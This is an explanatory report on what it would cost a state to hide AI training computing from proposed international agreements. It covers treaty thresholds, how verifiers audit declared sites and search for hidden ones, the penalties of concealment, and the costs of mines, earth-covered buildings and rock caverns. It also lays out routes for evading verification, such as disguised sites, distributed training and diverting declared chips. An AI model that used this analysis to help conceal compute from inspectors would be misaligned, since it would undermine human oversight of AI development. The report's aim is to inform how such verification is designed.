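# What it costs a state to hide AI computing from an international agreement

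## Large AI training sites and the agreements that would limit them

Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would cap how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A state could sign such an agreement and then cheat by running AI chips at sites it never reported. The cost of cheating this way, and the computing power it could yield, depend on the physical characteristics of large AI sites and on how low the agreement sets its caps.

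### What a training cluster is

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's outputs on a large amount of data. Training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. An Nvidia H100, for some years the standard chip for this work, performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 8-bit precision common in training. A single H100 would therefore have needed some 8,000 years to train Grok 4, while 100,000 of them, running at full speed without faults, could have done it in a month.

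That only works if the chips exchange data constantly. In one common arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, works through its own share of the data, and pools its results with all the other groups before the next step begins. Slow links leave expensive chips idle, so builders use very fast ones and pack the chips close together. The result is a training cluster, which is thousands of AI chips wired to work on one training run as if they were one machine. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 chips in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for racks commonly found in data centers that do other work.

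Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat. Chips do no mechanical work and store almost no energy, so the current that switches their transistors ends up warming the silicon and wiring. Only a trace of the energy leaves the building as signals in cables. A site that draws 100 megawatts (MW) therefore produces about 100 MW of heat. Air cannot carry heat away from such dense racks fast enough, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips, transfer the heat to a water loop, and release it outdoors through chillers or cooling towers.

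### Measuring a site

Large data centers hold different chips, such as several generations of Nvidia's, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Analysts measure their combined capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the AI computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calculates a site's H100e by dividing the total peak 8-bit operations per second of all its chips by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the figure for one H100. The unit measures arithmetic speed and leaves out memory and networking, which also matter for training, though less.

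A site's electricity use can be given as IT power, which is what reaches the computers, or as facility power, which is everything the site draws, including cooling and electrical losses. Dividing facility power by IT power gives the power usage effectiveness, or PUE; a PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, while the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW and more. Cooling uses the most power on hot days, so when Epoch estimates the most that a site could draw, it assumes a ratio of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Headlines may use either figure for a site's power. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW of IT power, but its developer planned it as a 1,200 MW site.

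### The largest sites today

The largest operating AI data center is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. In early November 2026 Epoch still put it at about 946 MW of IT power, second to Amazon's New Carlisle site; the latest estimate is 1,246 MW, which puts it first. These are the five largest sites by power in Epoch AI's database:

| Site | Chip owner | IT power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
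| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 H100e |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e |

Power is an inexact guide to computing capacity. New Carlisle draws a quarter more power than Abilene but delivers a fifth less computing capacity, because the two sites use different chips. The figures are estimates that Epoch AI builds from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that a power figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A large site may not be a single large cluster, since owners often divide a campus among users and workloads.

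These sites are recent. In September 2024 the largest one had computing power equal to 100,000 H100 chips (100,000 H100e), and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled about every seven months since.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* records that workers began clearing land at the Abilene site at the end of May 2024 and that the first of eight buildings was running by about 26 September 2025, sixteen months later. Epoch estimates that the last two buildings followed around 1 November 2026. It had earlier expected the project to take about two years, $32 billion and a few thousand construction workers. It now puts the cost at $31.2 billion, and some 3,000 workers were on the site in July 2025. About two thirds of such a sum goes on servers and networking. In Epoch's cost model, a gigawatt of IT power requires $26 billion of computing equipment and $12 billion of buildings, land and utility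 works.

One Abilene building holds about 127,000 H100e, cost about $3.9 billion and needs about 147 MW of facility power. Rounding these figures to a reference site of 100,000 H100e drawing about 150 MW gives a convenient measure of what a cheating state would have to hide.

### What the proposed agreements would restrict

The strictest of the detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think that AI smarter than humans would probably kill everyone if companies built it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty text for a coalition under the United States and China. It has three bands for new training runs:

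- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must report the run in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically at the site.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without asking.

A lower ceiling of 10²³ operations applies to further training of models that already exist.

Nobody can observe computing operations from outside, so the draft also limits hardware. Any group of connected or co-located chips totaling more than 16 H100e would have to be in a facility that the state has declared and that inspectors can access. States would have 120 days to gather these clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than hobbyists spend, and would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. Someone who stayed within the hardware limit would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. Scher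 and colleagues call their numbers best guesses.

Other proposals set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found thresholds in four. Besides the draft treaty, these are *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. Two of them also cap the speed of a cluster, in operations per second. The table converts those caps to H100e at the H100's 16-bit speed; at 8-bit speed the numbers would be half as large.

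| Proposal | Ban on training above | Ban on clusters above | License or monitoring for training above | License or monitoring for clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | – | 10²² | 16 H100e |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | about 10,000 H100e | 10²⁵ | about 100 H100e |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | about 100,000 H100e | 10²⁵ | about 1,000 H100e |

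The thresholds in the proposed training bans therefore differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues set theirs below what developers had already reached (the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations) to leave a margin. Researchers have historically cut the computation needed for a given ability about threefold each year, so a cap that looks safe when the parties sign it may not look safe five years later. Their draft also restricts research on AI algorithms for the same reason.

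No agreement of this kind is in force. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI in general. The White House text, reprinted by ChinaTechNews.com (2026) in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, commits the two governments to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to open a channel for talking about AI incidents. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in late November that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, and that neither side has explained how this would work. None of these commitments limits training runs or requires anyone to declare chips. Scher and colleagues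 concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet, and they sketch a staged route that would begin with transparency measures.

### The two tasks of a verifier

If states did sign, each would suspect the others of training in secret and would want proof that they were not. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly from the RAND research institute, proposes a scheme built on declarations. Owners of large clusters report what they have and what they run on it, and inspectors check that the reports are true and that the reported work is legal. Because the reports could still leave something out, the verifier must also account for all the use of the data centers it knows about and find any that it does not know about.

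Inspectors can audit a declared data center, which is one that the state has reported and opened to monitoring. They can install power meters, tap the network between chips, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared result. If the chips could have done much more work than the reports account for, the owner has to explain the difference.

Finding a hidden site is harder to plan because the verifier doesn't know where to install a meter. It depends instead on spies, whistleblowers, interviews, sales records and satellite images. Public data is a poor guide to how much computing capacity these sources would miss. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is presumably in ordinary commercial sites that Epoch has not yet catalogued, but a verifier would have to establish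 that country by country. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how each part of enforcement holds up as the permitted amount of computation shrinks, and concluded that the search for hidden capacity fails first.

Baker and colleagues treat verification as only as strong as its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat will exploit the task at which the verifier is least likely to catch it. They add that this assumes the state has no other reason, such as cost, to prefer one route. But if a hidden site costs several times as much as an open one, or can only be small, a state may prefer to risk detection by inspectors at its declared data centers, and a verifier with limited resources should watch those more closely.

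### Frontier-scale and agreement-breaking scale

People who doubt that a state could hide AI training usually have sites like Colossus 2 in mind. Epoch argues that thousands of construction workers and acres of cooling equipment make such a project much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was. This argument applies to frontier-scale computing, meaning clusters comparable to the largest in open operation at the time, currently about a million H100e. A cheating state may need far less. The relevant threshold for the agreement is agreement-breaking scale, the size at which a site can exceed the limit that the parties set.

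Simple arithmetic shows how far apart the two can be. By the rate that Scher and colleagues use for their 16 chips, one H100e does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, half its 8-bit peak. With the reference site's 1.5 kilowatts of facility power per H100e, clusters of different sizes would reach the proposed limits in roughly these times:

| Cluster | Facility power | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
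|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100e | 0.15 MW | 4 months | 3 years | 300 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 1.5 MW | 12 days | 4 months | 30 years |
| 10,000 H100e | 15 MW | 1 day | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 150 MW | 3 hours | 1 day | 4 months |

The reference site has about a fifteenth of the capacity of Colossus 2, well short of the frontier. It would break a 10²⁴ limit in an afternoon. A site a hundredth the size would break it in less than two weeks while drawing 1.5 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that satellites can reliably pick out data centers below about 10 MW. To break a 10²⁷ limit, the cheating state would need something like the whole reference site for four months. Even that limit is below frontier scale, since Colossus 2 would pass it in about eight days if its owner used the whole site for one run.

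Baker and colleagues designed their verification scheme for thousands of chips working for several months, which comes to at least 10²⁵ operations, and they do not claim it would catch anything smaller. A treaty with a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations and a 16-chip rule would therefore ban a good deal that their methods might miss.

Small violations differ in how much they matter. One secret run just over 10²⁴ operations would give a state nothing new, because dozens of models already exceed that line (Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 in mid-2025). But an agreement that holds would also stop the open frontier from advancing. A state that secretly ran 100,000 H100e for four months while everyone else kept to 10²⁴ would complete a training run a thousand times larger than any its rivals could legally start.

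## The four costs of hiding: money, efficiency, size and time

The lead a cheating state would gain from a secret site depends on how much computing the site still delivers once hidden. Hiding carries a concealment penalty, which is the extra money, lost efficiency, lost size or lost time compared with building the same capacity openly. This penalty should be measured against the same state's open sites. A country that cannot buy Nvidia's chips pays more for computing whether it hides or not, so that extra cost is not part of the penalty.

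Money is the easiest of these for a rich state to bear, partly because buildings, land and utility works make up only about a third of a data center's price. If hiding doubled that third without changing the price of the chips, the reference site would cost about $4 billion instead of $3 billion.

A hidden site is less efficient when it has to pump its heat away through long pipes or run with too few technicians. It then uses more electricity than an open site would, or gets less work out of its chips.

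Sometimes a hidden site can't be made larger, however much the state spends. If the river beside a tunnel can absorb only 20 MW of heat without anyone noticing, a state that wants to run 40 MW has to build a second site and get the two to work together.

Lost time is the only one of the four costs that a state cannot recover by spending more money later. Extra chips can make up for a late start, but only if the state has them and the deadline has not passed. Delay also matters more than expense to commercial builders. In the model behind Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, returns depend most on how soon a data center gets power, and less on energy costs and tax incentives. A cheating state has no investors to satisfy, but each extra month of construction gives others more time to find the site.

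A hiding place can do well on one of these measures and very badly on another. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a training run on 100,000 H100e on the seabed. Cooling would be very efficient. Microsoft's Project Natick, which sank test capsules off California and Scotland, kept its cooling overhead to 3% of facility power. But the larger capsule drew only 240 kilowatts. Even with capsules of 2 megawatts each, the site would need 75 to 100 of them, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables.

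Repairs would be a bigger problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Common faults in such clusters need a person to reseat a connector or clean an optical fiber. Teague and colleagues think a well-resourced state could manage this, but the project would cost much more and take much longer.

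### Computing delivered by a date

One formula puts these costs on a common scale. The computation that a site completes by a given date is:

compute delivered = usable chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × running time

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training, after accounting for time lost waiting for data or repairs. Running time starts when the site opens, so construction delay shortens it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, describes two ways to estimate training compute, one from the hardware and the other from the size of the model.

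A chip is usable only if the state both owns it and can power it:

usable chips = the smaller of (chips owned) and (facility power ÷ PUE ÷ power per chip)

Power per chip includes a share of the power used by the surrounding servers and network. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 MW by themselves, but Teague and colleagues put the total with servers and switches near 150 MW, or about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives a lower figure of about 1.2 kilowatts per chip, based on 6 MW for 5,000 chips. If the reference site has a PUE of 1.1, its 150 MW of facility power leaves 136 MW for the computers, or 1.36 kilowatts per H100e, which is between the two estimates.

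An H100 performs at most 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, half its 8-bit speed. With 40% utilization for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the reference site delivers:

100,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about 60% of the computation behind Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI has on record.

The assumed speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip per second is cautious; Scher and colleagues' rule of thumb is 10¹⁵. The reference site would need about ten months to reach a limit of 10²⁷ operations at the slower rate, compared with about four at the faster one. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that 27 million H100e would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, which implies 1.3 × 10¹⁵ per chip per second. The choice of rate alone can therefore change an estimate threefold, which is more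 than bad cooling is likely to change it.

Each kind of penalty affects the formula differently. The table changes one thing at a time at the reference site:

| Change | H100e running | Days of running | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 90 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Site costs 30% more | 100,000 | 90 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| PUE rises from 1.1 to 1.5, same facility power | 73,000 | 90 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
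| Site cannot exceed 15 MW | 10,000 | 90 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Site opens 45 days late, same deadline | 100,000 | 45 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |

With a PUE of 1.5, only 100 MW reaches the computers, and output falls by 27% (1.1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.73). A hidden site could plausibly have a PUE that high. According to Teague and colleagues, older air-cooled data centers used 25 to 40% of their electricity for cooling. Cooling alone therefore implies a PUE between 1.33 and 1.67.

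The state could recover the loss by running for 123 days instead of 90, or by supplying 205 MW instead of 150. *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* (Tom's Hardware) reports that some Chinese regions paid $56 per megawatt-hour in 2025. At that price, the extra 55 MW would cost less than $7 million over the 90 days. Paying for the electricity would be easier than generating it and getting rid of the heat without being noticed.

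A longer training run needs no new equipment, and developers working openly have also lengthened their runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and thinks runs may stop getting longer around 2027. Past a certain length, a developer does better to wait and start with improved chips and methods. An agreement that slowed improvement in both would weaken the reason to wait, so a covert program might sensibly train for much longer than 90 days.

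### Short of chips or short of power

The 27% loss applies when the program is power-limited, meaning that the state has more chips than it can power. If the state has more power than its chips can use, the program is chip-limited, and poor cooling does not reduce its computing. Suppose the state has only 50,000 H100e to put in its 150 MW site. They need 68 MW, so the PUE could rise to 2.2 before any chip had to shut down.

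China's domestic chip industry is in roughly this position. Epoch AI finds that Huawei's output depends on its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing capacity as Nvidia. Electricity is plentiful by comparison, so Huawei can sell a system that outperforms Nvidia's GB200 rack but uses four times as much power. Tom's Hardware judged this tradeoff reasonable for China.

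A covert program that began by diverting a large stock of chips could have the opposite problem. According to the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a median estimate of 1.5 million H100e for a secret Chinese effort, before allowing for detection. Those chips would need more than 2,000 MW at the reference site's 1.5 kilowatts of facility power per H100e.

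When power is scarce, the type of chip matters a great deal. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia that gets 81,000 H100e out of 170 MW of IT power, using Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. The Abilene site, with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, needs about 0.81. With a PUE of 1.1, the difference looks like this:

| Chips | IT power per H100e | Facility power for 100,000 H100e | H100e that 150 MW can run |
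|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 2.1 kW | 231 MW | 65,000 |
| Nvidia H100 (reference site) | 1.36 kW | 150 MW | 100,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 0.81 kW | 89 MW | 169,000 |

Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, 100,000 H100e would need 94 MW after one year and 37 MW after three. A covert program benefits only if it can obtain the new chips. If chip tracking worked from the day the agreement was signed, the program would be limited to the chips it had already set aside, and its power needs would not fall.

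### The argument that hiding is impractical

Many proposals for AI agreements rest on the idea that large sites are too conspicuous to hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that large-scale AI development takes so much physical equipment that outsiders can monitor it more easily than data or algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China, says that most chips sit in data centers that use whole power plants' worth of electricity, which makes them "hard to hide".

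To get from there to the conclusion that a state could not secretly train at frontier scale, one needs five premises:

1. Frontier-scale training needs hundreds of megawatts.
2. A state cannot hide a site that large by ordinary means, such as disguising it as a factory.
3. Extraordinary means, such as tunnels and private power plants, leave the site too small or finish it too late.
4. Small sites cannot cheaply pool their chips for one training run.
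5. The state cannot divert chips from declared data centers, or secretly use them where they are.

A cheating state needs only one of these to be false. Even if all five are true, we can infer little from them about hiding enough computing to break an agreement. Under the strictest proposals, a megawatt or two would be enough.

The power requirement is hard to dispute today, since a million H100e of the type used at Abilene would need about 800 MW. It would no longer hold if someone found a way to get frontier results from much less hardware. If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, as it has historically, two years of progress could cut an 800 MW job to about 90 MW. In open competition, developers use such gains to train better models, so the frontier advances. An agreement that held the frontier still would give a cheater time to catch up, unless it also slowed research on more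 efficient training methods.

It is less certain that ordinary disguise fails. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier that found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below, but the owners of those sites were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten write that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, though the larger size would be difficult to hide. A heavy electrical load would not prove that a site runs AI, since some American cryptocurrency mines draw up to 500 MW. Teague and colleagues consider an ordinary industrial building an easier hiding place than an underground mine or the seabed. One confirmed AI site of 100 MW or more that capable analysts had looked for and missed would refute the claim that disguise fails. A blind trial, with disguised sites among real factories, would test that claim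 without waiting for a violation.

For extraordinary means, the case to look for is an underground hall of 100 MW or more, with its own power and cooling, built in not much more than the sixteen months that Abilene's first building took. A state might also build before it signs. The delay would then not set it back under the agreement, and the most visible work would be finished before the search began.

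Research on distributed training, which spreads one run over several data centers, challenges the premise about small sites. Clark (2025), in his newsletter Import AI, described a Google DeepMind method that cuts the bandwidth such training needs about a hundredfold. Scher and Thiergart argue that a state could easily afford to split 100,000 H100s among twenty sites of 5,000 if that added 30% to the cost, though the 30% is their illustration, not a measured figure. Epoch AI expected companies to keep training mostly in single data centers for about two years because those sites were growing fast enough, which is not evidence that splitting a run works badly. A frontier-size run over ordinary long-distance links, with only a modest loss of speed, would refute the premise.

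Diverting declared chips could make hidden construction unnecessary. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to keep these chips under control, because inspectors can have the power cut off as a last resort. That expectation would be wrong if inspectors could not account for a large enough share of the computing. In a state with two million declared H100e, a 5% gap would equal the computing of the whole reference site. The power and cooling would already be in place, so there would be no construction to notice.

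## Building underground: cost and construction time

The cost of putting a data center underground depends mostly on whether an excavated space already exists. Moving into an old mine, covering a concrete building with earth, and blasting a new cavern out of rock all have different costs and schedules. Estimating any of them starts with how much floor space the equipment needs.

### Floor space

Modern AI racks need little floor space. The reference site's 136 MW of IT power would supply fewer than 1,400 racks like Nvidia's NVL72, at 100 kilowatts each. At 3 m² per rack, including a share of the aisles, they would take up about 4,000 m², a little more than half a soccer pitch. Transformers, batteries and pumps need additional space, and the amount depends on the design.

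Torus, an American company, sells one of the most compact designs, a factory-built block holding 576 of Nvidia's B300 chips. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Torus Foundry Sells 12-Week Inference Blocks on Grid Capacity That Already Exists* (2026), the 1.2 MW unit occupies 577 square feet, or 54 m². That is 45 m² per megawatt, which probably excludes the equipment that releases the heat outdoors. Koopmanschap and Barten use a larger figure of roughly 2,000 m² for a 10 MW facility, or 200 m² per megawatt.

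Intacture, a data center that opened in 2026 inside a working dolomite mine in the Italian Alps, is much roomier. *A European First from Italy's National Recovery Plan* (2026), a press release from GPI, an Intacture shareholder, reports a capacity of 6 MW and two main tunnels 12 m wide and 170 m long. If each tunnel is 170 m long, Intacture has 680 m² of main-tunnel floor per megawatt.

For 150 MW, these ratios give 6,700, 30,000 and 102,000 m². The largest is unlikely for an AI site. Chapman (2024), in *A Look at the World's First Data Center in an Active Mine*, reported that Intacture's planners then expected about 1,000 racks for 5 MW, or 5 kW a rack, which is a twentieth of what an NVL72 draws.

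### Old mines

The Lefdal Mine data center on Norway's west coast occupies a former mine for olivine, a mineral used in steelmaking. ABB, which supplied its electrical equipment, describes a six-story complex 150 m inside a mountain, in operation since May 2017. The project became public in 2015, about two years before the data center opened.

After nearly nine years, Lefdal had less than a fifth of its advertised potential capacity in operation. BeBeez, a business news site, reports that Lefdal has up to 120,000 m² of floor space in 75 halls, most of them still empty, and could eventually reach 200 MW. 3i Infrastructure, an investment company that agreed in 2026 to buy a majority stake, put the operating capacity at 37 MW, with another 43 MW under construction.

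Much of the delay is probably commercial, since a landlord fits out halls as customers sign up. Electricity was also a limit. The site had 20 MW until 2023, when a connection to the regional 132-kilovolt network raised the supply to 80 MW, according to Datacenter Forum. A state with chips waiting could fill the halls faster, but only if it had enough electricity.

Lefdal uses only one of its six levels. If the levels are similar in size, 80 MW will eventually occupy about 20,000 m², or 250 m² per megawatt, which is close to Koopmanschap and Barten's figure.

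With the newest chips, Lefdal's present 37 MW could run roughly 100,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) projects that another Norwegian site will run 265,000 H100e on 92 MW of IT power by the end of 2026. That is 0.35 kilowatts per H100e, about a quarter of what the reference site needs.

Some countries have plenty of suitable space. The *Hong Kong Underground Space Study Executive Summary*, which the engineering firm Arup prepared for the city's Civil Engineering and Development Department around 2011, mentions 2.3 million m² of old limestone mines in Kansas City. Businesses already use them for warehouses, factories and offices. The reference site would need little more than 1% of that area.

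A state that reuses a mine pays almost nothing for excavation, but it still has to secure loose rock, lay floors and drain the halls. These costs vary too much between mines for a standard price to be useful. TechTarget's *Benefits and challenges of underground data centers* warns that existing mines and bunkers may be unavailable or remote, and that nearby water causes leaks and damp. The delay could be a few months for a dry mine with a good road and a strong power line, or years if the power line is missing.

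### Buildings covered with earth

Contractors can build a covered building without tunneling, by digging a pit, casting a concrete box in it and putting some of the soil back on top. Three meters of wet soil weighs about six tonnes per square meter, so the box needs a far heavier roof than a warehouse does, and more columns to hold it up.

If the box has 30,000 m² of floor and a 7 m ceiling, a meter of concrete above and below, with some more for walls and columns, comes to about 70,000 m³. At an assumed $1,000 per cubic meter of concrete in place, plus $30 per cubic meter to move 300,000 m³ of soil, the structure would cost about $80 million, or $380 per cubic meter of indoor space. These assumptions are round numbers, but the structure would have to cost several times more to add much to the reference site's $2 billion of servers and networking.

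Digging goes quickly because machines can work on the whole area at once. At 5,000 m³ a day, they would finish the pit in two months. The concrete might take another six months, though an ordinary building would also need some of that time. Groundwater is the most likely cause of an overrun. Unlike a tunnel, the pit is also exposed to satellites until the roof is on.

### New caverns

Crews excavate hard rock in rounds. They drill holes in the rock face, load them with explosives, detonate them, wait for fans to clear the fumes, and truck out the rubble. Then they secure the new roof with steel bolts and sprayed concrete. If each round advances the face by 4 m and the crew completes one a day, a tunnel of Intacture's dimensions (12 m wide and 7 m high) yields about 10,000 m³ of rock a month.

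Hong Kong's Civil Engineering and Development Department put the upper range for excavation and temporary support at HK$1,500 to 2,000 per cubic meter, or about $190 to $260. A permanent concrete lining brought the total to between $320 and $450. These figures reflect the high cost of building in a city, but they exclude preliminaries such as site setup and are about fifteen years old. Adding 50 percent for preliminaries and inflation gives roughly $300 per cubic meter without a lining and $600 with one.

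Excavation at Intacture cost at most about $940 per cubic meter. Its builders removed 63,000 m³ of rock, and Euronews (2025) put the cost of the whole project at €50.2 million, which Mining Digital converts to $58.95 million. The upper limit assumes that all of this money went on digging and none on power or cooling equipment.

A cavern site also needs access tunnels, cross-passages and shafts. Intacture's builders removed about 15 m³ of rock for each square meter of main floor. Project 816, a far larger Chinese excavation from the Cold War, has almost the same ratio. Applying it to the three floor areas gives these estimates for the reference site:

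| Case | Floor | Rock to remove | Price per m³ | Digging cost | Compared with $2 billion of servers and networking | Time to dig |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: Torus's density, no lining | 6,700 m² | 100,000 m³ | $300 | $30 million | 1.5% | 7 months |
| Middle: Koopmanschap and Barten's density, lined | 30,000 m² | 450,000 m³ | $600 | $270 million | 14% | 15 months |
| High: Intacture's layout and whole budget | 102,000 m² | 1.6 million m³ | $940 | $1.5 billion | 75% | 44 months |

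The times assume that crews first spend four months driving a 500 m access tunnel and then work on four faces at once. None of the cases includes room for a private power plant.

Excavation is therefore a modest share of the total cost in all but the high case. The high case overstates the cost of excavation because it includes Intacture's power and cooling equipment and assumes AI hardware is packed no more densely than ordinary office servers. With chips like those planned for Narvik, 100,000 H100e would need only about 38 MW of facility power, and the cavern would cost about $70 million at the middle case's density and price.

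Some of this money replaces what the state would have spent on a surface data center. *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, an unsigned web estimate and so weak evidence, puts the shell, site and land of a surface data center at $2,500 to $4,000 per kilowatt of IT power. That would be $340 million to $540 million for the reference site. The state wouldn't save that whole amount, because a cavern still needs floors, drains and inner walls, but the net cost of going underground could be well below $270 million.

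Estimates from the construction industry disagree on whether building underground costs more. Data Center Dynamics reported that Eccus, a Swiss company that designs underground tubes for data centers, expects them to cost 10 to 20% less than surface buildings once the price of land is included. Eccus wants to sell these tubes and intends them for crowded cities. The Hong Kong Development Bureau's *Cavern development and challenges* describes cavern projects as relatively expensive and slow. The expense matters less for a building full of AI chips than for a sewage works or a warehouse, where the structure is a large part of the price.

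Intacture's owners took more than two years to complete the main works after setting up their company in September 2023. They finished digging in 2024 and spent 2025 installing equipment. GPI counts the development phase as complete in December 2025, though the Provincia autonoma di Trento's *Il vicepresidente Spinelli con il presidente di CINECA in visita* (2026) announced the end of the main works only in April 2026. ECOticias reported that the center is starting with 800 kW and will expand in stages to 6 MW.

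If the reference site also needed a year of installation after the digging, it would open after 19 months in the low case, 27 in the middle case and 56 in the high case, compared with 16 months for the first building at Abilene. Builders could save some time by installing racks in finished halls while crews blast elsewhere, if they can keep dust and vibration away from the equipment.

Digging at more faces at once would also speed up excavation, until the access tunnel could hold no more trucks. Broken rock takes up about 50% more space than solid rock, so the middle case produces about 45,000 truckloads of 15 m³ each, or about 130 a day over eleven months.

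Tunnel projects often overrun, usually because the rock is worse than expected from the test borings. If the middle case overran by half, the digging would cost about $400 million and take 22 months. A program that buys $2 billion of servers can absorb the extra $135 million more easily than the extra seven months.

### Project 816

China has dug an underground space about as large as the high case requires. In the 1960s it began hollowing out a mountain near Chongqing for a reactor that would make plutonium for nuclear weapons. Guinness World Records' *Largest manmade cave* gives a volume of 1,500,792 m³ and dates of 1966 to 1984. The South China Morning Post's *China rebrands cold war nuclear bunker as tourist attraction* gives a start date of 1967 and an area of 100,000 m².

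Some 60,000 soldiers worked on the project and at least 70 people died, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The project cost 740 million yuan, according to government figures cited by the magazine MagLoft, which also reports that the plant was 85% complete when the Central Military Commission canceled it. The cost works out to about 490 yuan per cubic meter, not adjusted for inflation, and includes work other than digging.

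The long schedule is a poor guide to what China could do now. The soldiers removed an average of about 7,000 m³ a month over the whole period, less than the 10,000 m³ assumed above for a single modern face. China also shifted its priority from preparing for war to economic growth, and the army never finished the plant.

The secrecy is harder to interpret. China kept the plant secret throughout construction despite its large workforce, but foreign intelligence services may still have detected it. Satellites also photographed the ground far less often in the 1970s than they do today.

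### What depth adds

Hiding a data center from view takes only a few meters of cover. States go deeper mainly to protect a site from bombs, as Iran did with its Fordow enrichment plant. A state that only wants to conceal its AI program could avoid most of the expense of building deeper.

Building deep can also be cheap. A level tunnel into a steep mountainside gains cover the further in it goes, and Intacture's server rooms have about 100 m of rock above them. On flat ground, trucks need a ramp, which at a slope of one in ten must be a kilometer long to reach a depth of 100 m. A ramp with a cross-section of 40 m² costs $24 million at the middle case's price, about 1% of the price of the servers. But digging it at 4 m a day takes eight months, and crews can't start on the halls until the ramp reaches that depth. A second ramp or a shaft would shorten the wait only if it got there sooner.

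The halls themselves cost about the same at 50 m as at 150 m if the rock is equally good. Rock temperature rises by roughly 3°C for every 100 m of depth, which is trivial compared with the heat from the chips. The pressure of the rock above becomes a serious problem at depths of many hundreds of meters, but a site meant only to be out of sight does not need to be that deep.

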